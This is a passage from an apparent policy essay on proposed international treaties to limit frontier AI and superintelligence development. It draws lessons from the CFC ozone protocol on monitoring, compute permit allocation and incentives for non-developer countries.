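Supporters of an AI treaty consider it urgent because they see the present concentration of frontier AI development as temporary. A 2026 essay in *Persuasion* argues that the size of the industrial process makes monitoring possible. It warns that within a few years, better algorithms and smaller chips could let groups too small to monitor build superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) say they believe their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but concede that new methods could weaken it and that the political will does not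 yet exist.

The CFC record partly supports this view. The Protocol's founding members used their control of production to get other countries to join, and they had about a decade before developing countries became the main source of CFCs. If the leaders in AI are only months ahead, governments would have to move much faster than they did on ozone, where the first limits came 13 years after Molina and Rowland's paper.

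Gomes argues that limits on open-weight models would leave a few foreign companies in control, make poorer countries more dependent on them, and push users towards suppliers that nobody monitors. He would rather build safeguards into chips and let models circulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) expresses doubt that governments could monitor smaller developers, since AI capabilities spread quickly, but considers rules for the frontier achievable. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of countries other than the United States and China build frontier AI together before the American and Chinese lead becomes permanent. That would reduce their dependence, but it would also add another party whose consent any limit would require.

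Much of this would depend on how a limit allocates permission to train. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) draws on the European Union's carbon market, in which companies trade permits under a falling cap. If regulators gave AI companies permits based on past computing use, as EPA gave CFC allowances based on 1986 output, today's leaders would receive almost all of them. Favoring incumbents mattered little for CFCs because the allowances were due to fall to zero. Permits for computing power might last indefinitely and grow more valuable every year. Auctioning them would avoid giving incumbents free permits, though the richest companies could still outbid everyone else.

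Countries without frontier developers would also want something in return for not building frontier models. The ozone treaty gave developing countries extra time to comply, but extra time would defeat the purpose of an AI limit if a single violation could be catastrophic. Scher points instead to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which offered countries without nuclear weapons access to nuclear power. The AI equivalent would be access to existing models and to monitored computing power, and the countries that hold most of the chips could offer both.
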